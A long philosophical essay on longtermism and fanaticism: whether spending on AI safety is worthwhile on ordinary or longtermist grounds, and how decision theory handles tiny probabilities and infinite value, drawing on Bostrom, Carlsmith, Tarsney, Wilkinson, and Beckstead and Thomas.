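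Of the roughly $320 billion in spending that they itemise, about $300 billion is for biosecurity and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On their least favourable inputs, that $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least one in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate implies a reduction of one in 10,000 for the same money, although that reduction is spread over a century.

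Ord's figure for AI is about 1% per decade. The 2026 expert medians for 2050 work out to between 0.4% and 2% per decade if the risk is spread evenly over the years until then. Ord's figure is within that range, but it may be somewhat high for an event that kills five billion people, because the experts were estimating the risk of a catastrophe that might kill far fewer.

The assumed cut of 0.1 percentage points is harder to check. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a huge number of possible worlds that all fit our present evidence, the precautions would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar but admit that a full defence would need more room than they have. For pandemics, they also argue that outbreaks as bad as COVID-19 happen about once a century, and that preventing those would be worth the money even if nothing worse were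 possible. AI has no such record of past disasters, so the AI part of the case rests on forecasts of something that has never happened.

### One person's share of the effort

All of these calculations multiply a small probability by a large number of lives, and Malde thought this was already fairly fanatical. Later in the exchange under Thornley's digest, Malde agreed that the risk itself might be high but pointed out that any one person can reduce it only very slightly.

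Shah replied that many ordinary actions would then be fanatical too. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, and a $25 donation is very unlikely to cause a charity to hand out another batch of bednets. Shah thought it was a mistake to require each action in a collection of very similar actions to have a reasonable chance of making a difference.

Malde suspected that the chances in these examples were higher than the chance of averting an existential catastrophe. Shah disagreed. He thought his own actions were more likely to avert one than his vote was to change the result of a US presidential election. Malde then accepted that voting and activism are fanatical, and said he had never opposed acting fanatically. But he thought that someone who gives to effective charities for decades can be more than 50% confident of saving a life. Shah asked why one person's donations should be counted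 together when many people's work on the same problem should not. Malde answered that individuals make choices, so he cared whether his own actions were fanatical.

The disagreement makes no difference to anyone who simply maximises expected value. If 10,000 people together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each lowers it by one in a million on average, which saves 8,000 present lives in expectation. The total is the same however it is divided among them.

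The disagreement matters to people who refuse to act on very small probabilities. Suppose each of the 10,000 people ignores any chance below one in 100,000. None of them will act, and the risk will stay a percentage point higher, even though they all think the reduction would have been well worth the effort. Shah is right to reject a rule that leads to this outcome.

But some gambles are still very unlikely to succeed when people's contributions are grouped together. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises you a fantastic reward if you hand over your wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, even if a million people hand over their wallets. Similarly, the positronium research in Dyson's Wager will probably achieve nothing however many donors support it. This suggests judging whether a gamble is fanatical by the chance that the whole effort succeeds. By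 that standard, AI safety is an ordinary precaution if the field can lower the risk by a percentage point, or even a tenth of one.

Whether work on AI risk can meaningfully reduce the danger is a factual question, and here Malde had a stronger point than the one about individuals. The one-in-100,000 chance he quoted was for a billion dollars' worth of work, not for one person's. Shah answered that he knew of nobody working on the problem who expected so little from $1 billion, except possibly Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two notably pessimistic researchers. But a commenter on Nanda's post noted that people in the field disagree about whether most safety research reduces the danger, and that many think careless work could increase it.

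Shah's comparison also obscures a difference between bednet donations and AI safety. Thousands of donations together are practically certain to save somebody, because each net protects different people. Extinction either happens or doesn't, so a field that lowers the risk from 5% to 4% still has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being the reason humanity survives. Voting is a better comparison, because an election also has a single outcome. Nanda's example of bridges and planes is better too. People expect far fewer than one failure in a thousand, even though most of the precautions on any given flight turn out to be unnecessary.

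A person deciding whether to join the effort still has to consider how much their own contribution would add. One commenter on Nanda's post expected the world to spend $100 billion on existential risk over the next century whatever he did. If so, a newcomer's money mostly pays for projects that others passed over, and it will achieve less than the average dollar spent.

### What present people would not pay for

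A policy based on the interests of people now alive would stop paying for more safety once it cost them more than it was worth to them. Shulman and Thornley consider this limit an advantage. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, or building sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and voters would not accept this for long.

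The limit rules out some things that a longtermist would want, such as refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild, because these would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. The amount per person need not be large, since $5 a year from each American would let the government spend $1.65 billion a year.

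They also argue that a strong longtermist policy would reduce existential risk only slightly more than theirs, because the most effective precautions already pass the ordinary test and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, though it doesn't show how quickly they set in. If the future is as large as Greaves and MacAskill believe, removing even a very small remaining risk would be worth a great deal.

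The two approaches differ more sharply on a long pause in AI development. A later commenter on Nanda's post supposed that a ten-year pause would halve a 2% risk of extinction, which would save about 80 million present lives in expectation. But around 68 million people would die in each year of the pause, and the commenter assumed that medical advances made with AI could have saved them all. On that assumption, the pause would lead to 680 million preventable deaths, more than eight times the number of lives it would save. For a longtermist, the benefit of a safer future would far outweigh the harm from the delay.

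The result depends mostly on this assumption. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of those deaths, the pause would lead to 68 million deaths, and its benefits would slightly outweigh that loss. Nanda agreed that long pauses look much worse to people who are not longtermists. But he replied that most people also care about their grandchildren and about humanity continuing, and that most safety work, including his own research, involves no such trade-off.

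### AI among other causes

Showing that AI work is worthwhile is easier than showing that nothing else is more important. Nanda accepts that a reasonable person could agree with the whole argument and still think climate change, global poverty or factory farming is a bigger problem. One commenter thought this concession undermined the essay's conclusion, because if people need longtermism to put AI first, then longtermism has important implications for what they should do. Nanda replied that disagreements about priorities usually turn out to be about facts. He often met people who thought AI safety was delusional, but very rarely anyone who shared his view of the danger and still put another cause first. He thought people who give great weight to animal welfare might be an exception.

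Alexander describes a choice on which people who agree about the facts can still disagree, depending on whether they count future generations. One option lifts a billion people out of poverty for certain. The other has a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only present people could choose either. A longtermist would choose to prevent the war, because extinction would also rule out all the generations that could have followed. Alexander admits to rigging the numbers to get this result and doubts that such choices often arise.

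MacAskill, replying to Alexander, agreed that global catastrophes matter enormously even to people who care only about the next twenty years. But he thought agreement between longtermists and others about what to do was fragile. If AI progress slowed and the danger in this generation faded, people working on AI risk for their own and their families' sake would have little reason to continue, while longtermists would look for the next-best way to protect the future. People who care mainly about the present might also decide that the cures and long lives AI could bring them are worth a small risk of catastrophe, and try to speed up AI progress.

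## What does it mean to maximise the probability of infinite value?

People with the large-finite or ordinary-stakes motive multiply the lives at stake by a change in probability. This stops working when an outcome has infinite value. Shah assumed that a fanatic would then choose whatever most increases the probability of infinite utility. But standard expected value theory doesn't recommend that, and the rules that do have very odd consequences.

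### Pascal's wager and the tie between all acts

The best-known argument from infinite value is Pascal's wager, by the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* gives its usual modern form. A person can wager for God, by believing or trying to believe, or against God. If God exists, wagering for God brings an infinite reward. The other three outcomes have finite values, *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> and *f*<sub>3</sub>. If the probability that God exists is *p*, the expected values are:

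- Wager for God: *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f*<sub>1</sub> = ∞
- Wager against God: *p* × *f*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *f*<sub>3</sub> = a finite number

Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite number doesn't change it. So it makes no difference whether *p* is a half or one in a trillion, or how many earthly pleasures a believer has to give up.

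The same arithmetic ruins the argument, as the philosophers Duff and Hájek noticed. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected value is ½ × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is infinite, so tossing the coin is as good as wagering outright. So is buying a lottery ticket and wagering only if it wins. Even a person who ignores the question and goes out for a hamburger has some chance of ending up a believer, so going out for a hamburger has the same infinite expected value, as does every other act.

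A donor who hopes for infinite value through human survival has the same problem. Writing the $10,000 cheque for AI safety has infinite expected value, but so does burning the money, because humanity might survive and achieve infinite value anyway.

Monton replied to Duff and Hájek that a person whose coin lands tails has the same reason to toss it again, and if they keep tossing, they are certain to wager for God eventually. Robertson answered that this certainty depends on the gamble. Someone who rolls a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one, and so on, has only a 50% chance of ever rolling the number that makes them wager. In any case, Monton's reply is little help with existential risk, because nobody can toss again after extinction.

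### Infinite good and infinite bad together

Infinite values can produce undefined expected values as well as ties. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) imagine a coin that brings infinite good if it lands heads and infinite bad if it lands tails. Its expected value is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Almost anyone would prefer a coin biased nine to one towards heads over one biased nine to one towards tails, but both also have the expected value ∞ − ∞, so the theory can't compare them. If someone gives some probability to infinite good and some to infinite bad whatever they do, the theory can't compare any of their options.

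A person could respond by denying that anything has infinite value. Bostrom thinks this works against Pascal, because someone who wouldn't stake everything on a tiny chance of heaven evidently doesn't want heaven infinitely much. But it doesn't work for people who believe that the value of a world is the sum of the value of its parts. If infinitely many lives are each good by at least some fixed amount, the sum is infinite regardless of what anyone wants.

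People who hold that view may also already live in an infinite world. Modern cosmology suggests that the universe probably contains infinitely many planets, and therefore infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Bostrom calls such a world canonically infinite. One person can add or remove only a finite amount of good, which changes neither infinite total. Preventing a famine and causing one would then be morally equivalent. Bostrom calls this result infinitarian paralysis, and he thinks any theory that implies it must be wrong.

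### Comparing probabilities instead

The obvious repair is to compare the probabilities directly, as Bostrom did when he preferred a 50% chance of heaven to a 1% chance. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed the principle that when the expected values are infinite, we should choose the act most likely to secure the infinite reward. On this principle, wagering for God is better than tossing a coin, and sending the cheque is better than burning it, provided the cheque helps.

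This principle is an addition to standard decision theory, whose continuity axiom rules out infinite values. Suppose a person prefers salvation to $1 and $1 to nothing. According to the axiom, some gamble between salvation and nothing must be exactly as good to them as $1. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, picture a dial that slowly lowers the chance of salvation. If salvation has infinite value, no setting makes the gamble exactly as good as $1, because the gamble is better at every setting above zero and worse at zero.

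Schlesinger's principle also takes no account of infinitely bad outcomes. Bostrom's extended decision rule does, and it is a fuller version of the two-step rule he sketched for Hanson in 1998. It works as follows:

1. For each available act *A*, calculate P(∞+ | *A*) − P(∞− | *A*). The first term is the probability, given *A*, that the world contains infinite good and at most finite bad. The second is the probability that it contains infinite bad and at most finite good. Keep only the acts for which the difference is largest.
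2. If more than one act is left, choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

An example with invented numbers shows how the steps fit together.

| | Chance of infinite good | Chance of infinite bad | Difference | Expected value if the world is finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 3 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 10 |
| Act B | 2 in a billion | 0 | 2 in a billion | 50 |
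| Act C | 1 in a billion | 0 | 1 in a billion | 10<sup>30</sup> |

The rule eliminates act C at the first step because its difference is only one in a billion. Acts A and B have the same difference, so the rule compares their finite value and picks B. The 10<sup>30</sup> that act C offers has no effect on the result. Schlesinger's principle would favour A, which has the best chance of infinite good, and someone who ignored infinite outcomes would choose C.

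A tiny difference in probability would also break the tie between A and B. If A's chance of infinite good were 3.000001 in a billion, A would win at the first step, although it is worth only a fifth as much as B in a finite world. With real probabilities an exact tie would be very unlikely, so finite value would hardly ever affect the choice.

A more cautious approach can rank some of these gambles without giving infinite value such strict priority. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes that people should reject an option only if another one stochastically dominates it. This means that, for any outcome, the other option gives at least as high a chance of something at least that good, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. The coin biased towards infinite good dominates the fair coin, and the fair coin dominates the one biased towards infinite bad. But none of acts A,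 B and C dominates another. A has the highest chance of infinite good, but a higher risk than B of infinite bad. B has a higher chance than C of infinite good, but C has by far the best finite value. A person who follows Tarsney's approach may therefore choose any of them. To prefer B to C, they must also hold that no amount of finite value can make up for a lower chance of infinite value.

### Which infinite worlds count

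The extended decision rule avoids infinitarian paralysis by leaving canonically infinite worlds out of both probabilities. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that the world is canonically infinite, and their options don't affect the chance of a purely good or purely bad infinity. Under the rule, they should act as though the world were finite, where feeding the starving is obviously better than genocide. Bostrom is uneasy about this because it makes the wrongness of genocide depend on a small chance that the universe is smaller than it looks.

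It also changes what maximising the probability of infinite value means. Shah raised the possibility that people might build computers able to run infinitely many simulations of happy people. If the universe already contains infinite good and infinite bad, those simulations would not turn it into a world with infinite good and only finite bad, so they would count for nothing under Bostrom's formula. Shah presumably meant the probability that humanity adds an infinite amount of value, which is a different quantity.

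Even in an otherwise finite universe, the formula excludes some infinite futures in which almost everyone is blissfully happy. If one life in a billion goes badly, an infinite population contains infinitely many bad lives, and their badness adds up to an infinite amount. Such a future is not an infinite good by Bostrom's definition.

### What the rule would sacrifice

Bostrom raises the main objection to his own rule. Suppose an act would raise the probability of infinite good by 10<sup>−16</sup> without affecting the probability of infinite bad, but would certainly destroy a million human species in a galaxy-scale disaster. The rule implies that it would be wrong not to do it, even though the act is almost certain to achieve nothing good. The donor with the infinite motive hoped to get the same increase from a $10,000 cheque, so the rule also implies that the cheque would be worth sending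 even if it destroyed a million human species.

Defenders of the rule might reply that such considerations cancel out. For every far-fetched story in which a terrible act leads to infinite good, someone can invent an equally likely story in which it leads to infinite bad. Bostrom answers that the cancellation would have to be perfect, right down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond. People's probabilities depend on hunches, loose analogies and the opinions of various authorities, and it would be almost miraculous if these left no remainder. If they do leave one, the rule requires people to make enormous sacrifices on the strength of a hunch. (Bostrom also considers factual assumptions on which the rule would recommend fairly ordinary behaviour.)

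In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith objects that an infinite fanatic ignores the odds and the quality of the prize. He imagines a miserable world whose inhabitants can press one of two buttons. The blue button is certain to create a utopia that lasts for trillions of years. The red button has an unimaginably small chance of creating a utopia that never ends. The infinite fanatic presses red, and would still press it on learning that the chance is far smaller than it seemed, that the button also tortures a vast number of kittens, or that the prize is a single lizard, barely conscious and slightly happy, floating in space for ever.

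The complaint about the odds applies only when the alternative is finite. When both options offer a chance of infinite value, Bostrom's rule ranks the larger chance higher. The complaint about quality applies in both cases. Under the rule, a 1.1% chance of the lizard beats a 1% chance of eternal utopia, because the formula has no term for how good an infinite good is.

A worse problem arises when an otherwise wonderful world has bad parts. In one of Carlsmith's examples, infinitely many people live in bliss for ever, but each of them once gets a speck in the eye. In another, infinitely many people suffer eternal torture, but each once gets to lick a lollipop. Both worlds contain infinite good and infinite bad, so neither counts in Bostrom's formula. Suppose a person must choose between the world of bliss for certain and a lottery that gives a tiny chance of the lizard and otherwise the world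 of torture. The formula gives zero for the world of bliss and slightly more than zero for the lottery, so the rule requires the lottery. Carlsmith discusses a very similar view and calls this result worse than almost any conclusion a philosopher has ever accepted.

### Giving infinite prizes different sizes

The rule ignores quality because it has only one positive infinity. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes and allow ordinary arithmetic with them. An unending future with one unit of value in each period is worth an infinite number, ω, and an unending future with two units per period is worth 2ω. A probability *p* of an outcome worth *k*ω is worth *pk*ω, which depends on both the probability and the quality of the outcome.

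If the lizard enjoys one unit a day and the utopia contains a thousand units a day, a 1.1% chance of the lizard is worth 0.011ω, far less than the 10ω that a 1% chance of the utopia is worth. Chen and Rubio get similar results from another system, the surreal numbers. In that system, the three coins have definite values of 0.8ω, zero and −0.8ω, which puts them in the order that almost anyone would choose.

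In the earlier example with an unknown long-run risk of extinction, the future was certain to end but had infinite expected length. Ord calculates that an expected length like this is roughly log(ω), which is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω. So any real chance of an unending future, however small, is worth more than a future of this kind.

This does not answer Bostrom's objection, because 10<sup>−16</sup> × ω is still greater than any finite loss. Another problem is that the value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … can be either about half of ω or about minus half of ω, depending on an arbitrary choice in how mathematicians construct the numbers. The values also depend on the order of addition. Time has a natural order, but to add up value across space Ord needs a central point to work outwards from, and physics doesn't provide one.

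### Comparing options one location at a time

In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) want to extend risk-neutral totalism to infinite worlds. This view ranks outcomes by their total value and risky options by their expected total value. They ask what an act changes for each value location, rather than trying to give infinite worlds a total value. A value location is whatever bears value when people add up the value of a world, such as a person or a point in space and time.

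When outcomes are certain, they compare two worlds by adding up the differences in value for each person. Suppose the people in one world have the values 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … and the same people in another have 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …, with ones continuing forever in both. Both totals are infinite, but the first world is worse by 1 for the first person, better by 1 for each of the next two, and the same for everyone else. The differences add up to 1, so the first world is better.

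For risky options, they add up differences in probability as well. Given two options *a* and *b*, take each location *l* and each value *v* that it could have, and calculate

*v* × [probability that *l* has value *v* under *a* − probability that *l* has value *v* under *b*].

If the sum of these terms is positive, *a* is better. A location that doesn't exist counts as zero. The sum must also be the same in any order, because people have no natural order.

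This principle deals with infinitarian paralysis simply. If an act changes the prospects of only finitely many people, everyone else contributes zero, so a person can ignore them when choosing. For example, preventing a famine is better than causing one, even if infinitely many other famines are happening far away.

The principle can also rank some acts that affect infinitely many people. Suppose an infinite population of people whose lives would each be worth 1 has a 0.50 probability of existing under one option and 0.51 under another. Each possible person adds 1 × 0.01 to the second option's advantage, and 0.01 + 0.01 + … grows without limit, so the second option is better. If that option also meant losing a million lives, each worth 1, the sum would start at minus a million, but the first 100 million possible people would offset this loss. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept this consequence.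 They think any view in the spirit of risk-neutral totalism should give infinite improvements absolute priority over finite ones.

So far this agrees with Schlesinger and Bostrom. It differs from them when the probability of an infinite population stays the same but the quality of its lives changes. Suppose two options each give a 10% chance of an infinite population. Under the first, there is a 5% chance that the population has lives worth 2 and a 5% chance that it has lives worth 1. Under the second, these chances are 5.1% and 4.9%. The second option is plainly better, but Bostrom's rule counts them as tied because the chance of infinite good is 10% either way.

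Tarsney and Wilkinson's basic principle can't rank this pair either. Each person contributes +0.002 for the better life and −0.001 for the worse one, so the total depends on the order in which you add the terms, as in the Pasadena game. They can fix this simply by measuring every life from a baseline of 1, so that a life worth 2 counts as 1 and a life worth 1 counts as zero. Each person then contributes +0.001, and the second option ranks higher.

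No such repair is available when the population includes both good and bad lives. Suppose the lives would alternate in value between 1 and −1, and an act raises the probability that the population exists from 0.50 to 0.51. The terms are then +0.01, −0.01, +0.01, −0.01, and so on. The sum grows without limit if we take two good lives for every bad one, and falls without limit if we take two bad lives for every good one. Neither order is more correct, so the principle gives no ranking. Under Bostrom's rule, the change in probability doesn't count.

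Another hard case is choosing the values or institutions of an infinite society. One arrangement would give people lives worth 2 and 6 alternately, and another would give them lives worth 3 and 4. The average in this order is 4 under the first arrangement and 3.5 under the second. But half the people are worse off under the first, and listing them in a different order could change the averages. A theory that takes into account people's positions in space and time could rank the two arrangements, but it would make those positions morally important.

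### Why no ranking keeps everything

These gaps are partly unavoidable, because in infinite worlds some very plausible principles contradict each other. One is the Pareto principle, on which a world is better than another with the same people if it is better for infinitely many of them and worse for none. The other is impartiality, which here means that only the pattern of welfare matters, and who gets which life makes no difference. Carlsmith illustrates the conflict with two worlds that contain the same people:

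| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| World 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

World 2 is better for persons 3, 7, 11 and so on, and worse for nobody, so by Pareto it is better. But each world has infinitely many people with welfare 1 and infinitely many with welfare 0, so we can pair every person in World 1 with a person in World 2 who has the same welfare, with nobody left over in either world. By impartiality, the two worlds are therefore equally good.

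A weaker Pareto principle, which applies only when everyone is better off, avoids this conflict but not all such conflicts. Imagine one person for each whole number, including negative numbers, whose welfare equals that number. Adding 1 to everyone's welfare makes each person better off, yet the new world still has exactly one person at each whole number.

In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) prove that how serious the conflict is depends on which levels of welfare are possible. They want to score infinite sequences of generations in a way that meets two conditions. Swapping finitely many generations must leave the score unchanged, and the score must rise whenever no generation is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. Such a score exists only if no set of possible welfare levels is ordered like the integers, in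 separate steps with no highest or lowest. A scale of whole numbers from 1 to 10 meets this requirement, but a scale that includes every value between 0 and 1 does not.

Where a score is possible, Dubey and Laguzzi construct one that stays the same however the generations are reordered, even if infinitely many of them move. But Worlds 1 and 2 must then have the same score, even though the share of listed people who do well is twice as large in World 2. Most philosophers who work on the problem would rather keep Pareto and weaken impartiality. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) examines a weaker impartiality requirement. If one world is at least as good as another, that must remain true when people swap places in the same way in both worlds. This allows World 2 to rank above World 1, because it doesn't require a world to be exactly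 as good as a rearranged version of itself.

Even if we keep Pareto, we still have to decide what the value locations are. Carlsmith describes a room in which Alice lives, then Bob, then Cindy, and so on for ever. In one world, each has 100 happy years. In another, each has 1,000 years that are slightly less happy but add up to a better life. The second world is better for every person, but the first is better at every moment. Someone who applied Pareto to both people and times would have to conclude that each world is better than the other.

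There is also no explicit rule that ranks every pair of infinite worlds while respecting Pareto and even the mildest form of impartiality, on which swapping finitely many people makes no difference. The most natural response is to accept that some worlds are incomparable, but someone who does so can end up paying for nothing. Carlsmith imagines someone who pays $1 to raise everyone's welfare by 1 in the world with a person for every whole number. They are then offered a world with the same pattern of welfare but entirely different people, and they may accept if the two worlds are incomparable. Next they are offered the original world in exchange, and they may accept that too, which leaves them where they started but $1 poorer.

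Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that infinite value probably strengthens the case for longtermism wherever options remain comparable, because nearly all the infinite effects a person could have would be in the far future. But if most choices that affect the far future turned out to be incomparable, they think this would be a good reason to give up risk-neutral totalism. They still consider risk-neutral totalism more plausible than the alternatives, such as caring less about people merely because they live later. They hope that incomparability is limited, but nobody has yet found a theory that would show whether it is.

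## Does accepting tiny chances of huge value commit one to pursuing infinite value?

Shah's claim (a) derives a requirement about infinite value from a principle about finite value, with the help of a few further principles. Most of these look harmless, so anyone who wants to pursue only finite value has to give up a principle they would probably like to keep.

### The argument from small trades

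Dyson's Wager, with its one-in-10<sup>100</sup> chance of infinitely many blissful lives, makes fanaticism look absurd. The best-known argument for fanaticism leads to such gambles through steps that each look sensible. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) tell it as a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The swap seems good, so you take it. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and keeps multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1% with each new offer. After an hour and 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and you die that night.

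You could insist that every swap was good, and that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. Or you could say that one of the swaps was bad, because at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny drop in probability. They call this timidity. The only other option is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. So every theory for ranking gambles must be reckless, timid or intransitive. The devil's exact numbers don't matter, because for anyone who isn't timid, some increase in the prize will always make up for the next small drop in probability.

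Wilkinson uses a chain like this to defend fanaticism about saving lives. He assumes only transitivity and a weak trade-off principle, which says that people should sometimes accept a slightly lower chance of success for a much larger benefit. If each trade reduces the probability of success by 0.1% of its current value, it takes about 230,000 trades to get from saving one life for certain to the odds in Dyson's Wager.

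Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity, which may still seem the natural place to stop because even a small drop in the probability of an enormous prize is a serious loss. They show that timid theories imply the same about prizes that were unlikely to begin with. If a raffle has a 10% chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 lives, a timid theory might imply that no machine with a 9.9% chance of working would be better, however many lives it saved. But an engineer could adjust the original machine to save 10,000 lives with a 1% failure rate, and 999 lives when it fails. That is plainly an improvement. A second adjustment, also an improvement, raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in a failure to 998. After 1,000 adjustments, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1003</sup> lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every adjustment made it better, the final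 machine is better than the original, and the timid theory is wrong.

Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must either rank gambles with the same structure differently when the stakes are larger, or let their ranking depend on absurdly small differences in probability. He adds that their choices must depend on distant events they can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. On his account, they may also have to make judgements they know they would reject if they learned more about those events.

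### From enormous value to infinite value

For someone who is reckless about years of happy life, a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite number of years is better than 100 years for certain. A one-in-a-trillion chance of eternity offers a better prize at the same odds, so it must also be better than the 100 years. The same reasoning works for any probability and any finite number of years. Beckstead and Thomas call the result infinity obsession, the view that any chance of an infinite payoff is better than any finite payoff for sure.

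Wilkinson takes the same step from finite to infinite prizes. In *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing*, a forum post introducing an early version of his defence, he notes that his finite principle implies the fanatical verdict in Dyson's Wager.

Infinity obsession only covers choices between some chance of infinite value and none, whereas Shah's claim is about making that chance as high as possible. Beckstead and Thomas close most of this gap with a principle called eventwise dominance. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it is at least as good supposing that some event happens, and better supposing that it doesn't.

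Suppose option A gives a 2% chance of an infinitely good future and otherwise nothing. Option B gives a 1% chance of the same infinite future and otherwise a utopia that lasts a trillion years. Assume that A delivers the infinite future whenever B does. In that 1% of cases, the options are equally good. In the other 99%, B gives the utopia for certain, while A gives about a one-in-99 chance of the infinite future. Infinity obsession implies that A is better in those cases, and therefore better overall, even if the utopia were longer or happier.

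These principles are weaker than expected value theory, but a reckless person has a special reason to examine them. Two tickets for separate St Petersburg games are exactly alike. Yet however the first game turns out, its prize is finite, and you would rather have the second ticket than that prize, so the second ticket seems better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory faces a version of this puzzle. To escape it, a reckless person must deny either that an option is better than another if it is better than every outcome the other could have, or that an option is at least as good as another if it would turn out at least as well no matter what happens.

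To block the argument for infinity obsession, one would have to deny that a gamble is at least as good as another if it is sure to turn out at least as well. A one-in-a-trillion chance of eternal life might then not be as good as the same chance of a long but finite life. Few people will want to accept that just to avoid thinking about infinity.

### What the two replies to the charge of fanaticism commit an advocate to

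Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their case for longtermism might fail. One of their replies uses Beckstead and Thomas's result to argue that avoiding fanaticism may have unacceptable consequences. An advocate who argues this way is defending the principle that leads to infinity obsession.

Their other reply does not use that principle. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a helmet or a seat belt to reduce that risk is not fanatical. On their estimate, the chance that $1 billion of work averts an AI catastrophe is at least ten times as large. An advocate can accept this argument and still refuse to act on chances below one in a billion. The chance in Dyson's Wager is far below that threshold, and the chance of infinite value may be too. If a surviving humanity has a one-in-a-million chance of achieving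 infinite value, the $1 billion raises the probability of that outcome by only one in 100 billion.

This reply works less well for one person's donation. A $10,000 donor changes the risk by about one in ten billion. The closest everyday comparison Greaves and MacAskill find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which reduces the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they suspect that people don't wear seat belts on short journeys for that reason. They are inclined to trust the verdict about society as a whole and to distrust intuitions about very low probabilities. A donor who distrusts those intuitions enough to give anyway is again closer to defending acting on tiny chances, unless the donor counts everyone's donations together, as Shah does.

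### Putting a ceiling on value

The most direct way to avoid infinity obsession is to say that value has an upper limit. Each further good then adds less than the one before, and eternity is worth no more than the limit, so a tiny chance of it is worth very little. Under expected value theory, timidity is equivalent to accepting such a limit.

An upper limit on value leads to strange choices. Suppose ten billion happy years come very close to the limit. One coin toss gives you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives you 10<sup>80</sup> happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Nearly everyone would choose the second toss, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that the extra years could add less value than the extra second of misery takes away. The limit also makes the value of helping people depend on how much good already exists.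 If great civilisations flourished in distant galaxies long ago, the universe may be so near the limit that freeing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would add almost no value.

A ceiling on value doesn't even rule out bets on tiny chances. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite refute a conspiracy theory that the past was full of horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the past was good, as it almost certainly was. Another would benefit a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling and the benefit to everyone adds little value, so the policy for the few may rank higher.

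Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, finds the same pattern in extinction risk. In an example with invented numbers, the ceiling is 1, a long, good future comes extremely close to it, and early extinction is worth 0. Saving a life adds 10<sup>-10</sup> if humanity soon dies out, and practically nothing if the future is already about as good as possible. With a 5% risk of extinction, saving a life has an expected value of 5 × 10<sup>-12</sup>. If the donor from the earlier example spends $10,000 on bednets, the two or three lives saved are worth little more than 10<sup>-11</sup>. Using the same money to lower the risk of extinction by one in ten billion is worth 10<sup>-10</sup>, about eight times as much.

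So a person can put an upper limit on value, have no interest in tiny chances of eternity, and still care more about slightly reducing extinction risk than about saving lives today. This person isn't a fanatic by Wilkinson's definition, and claim (a) doesn't apply to them.

The difficulty is being sure of the ceiling. Suppose a person thinks that value probably has a limit, but gives some credence to total utilitarianism, on which every additional happy life adds as much as the last. Beckstead and Thomas assume that each theory ranks gambles by expected utility, that the person does too, and that the person follows the theories whenever they all agree. (If some theories are indifferent and the rest favour an option, the person must favour it as well.) A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's own utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

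*u* = α<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>*n*</sub>*u*<sub>*n*</sub>

Because every theory has a weight above zero, the weighted sum has no ceiling if any one theory has none. Suppose a theory with a ceiling of 1,000 has a weight of 0.999, and a theory with no ceiling, which counts each life as 1, has a weight of 0.001. In a future with 10<sup>24</sup> lives, the first contributes at most 999 to the sum and the second contributes 10<sup>21</sup>. The person therefore acts recklessly, even though they think recklessness is probably a mistake.

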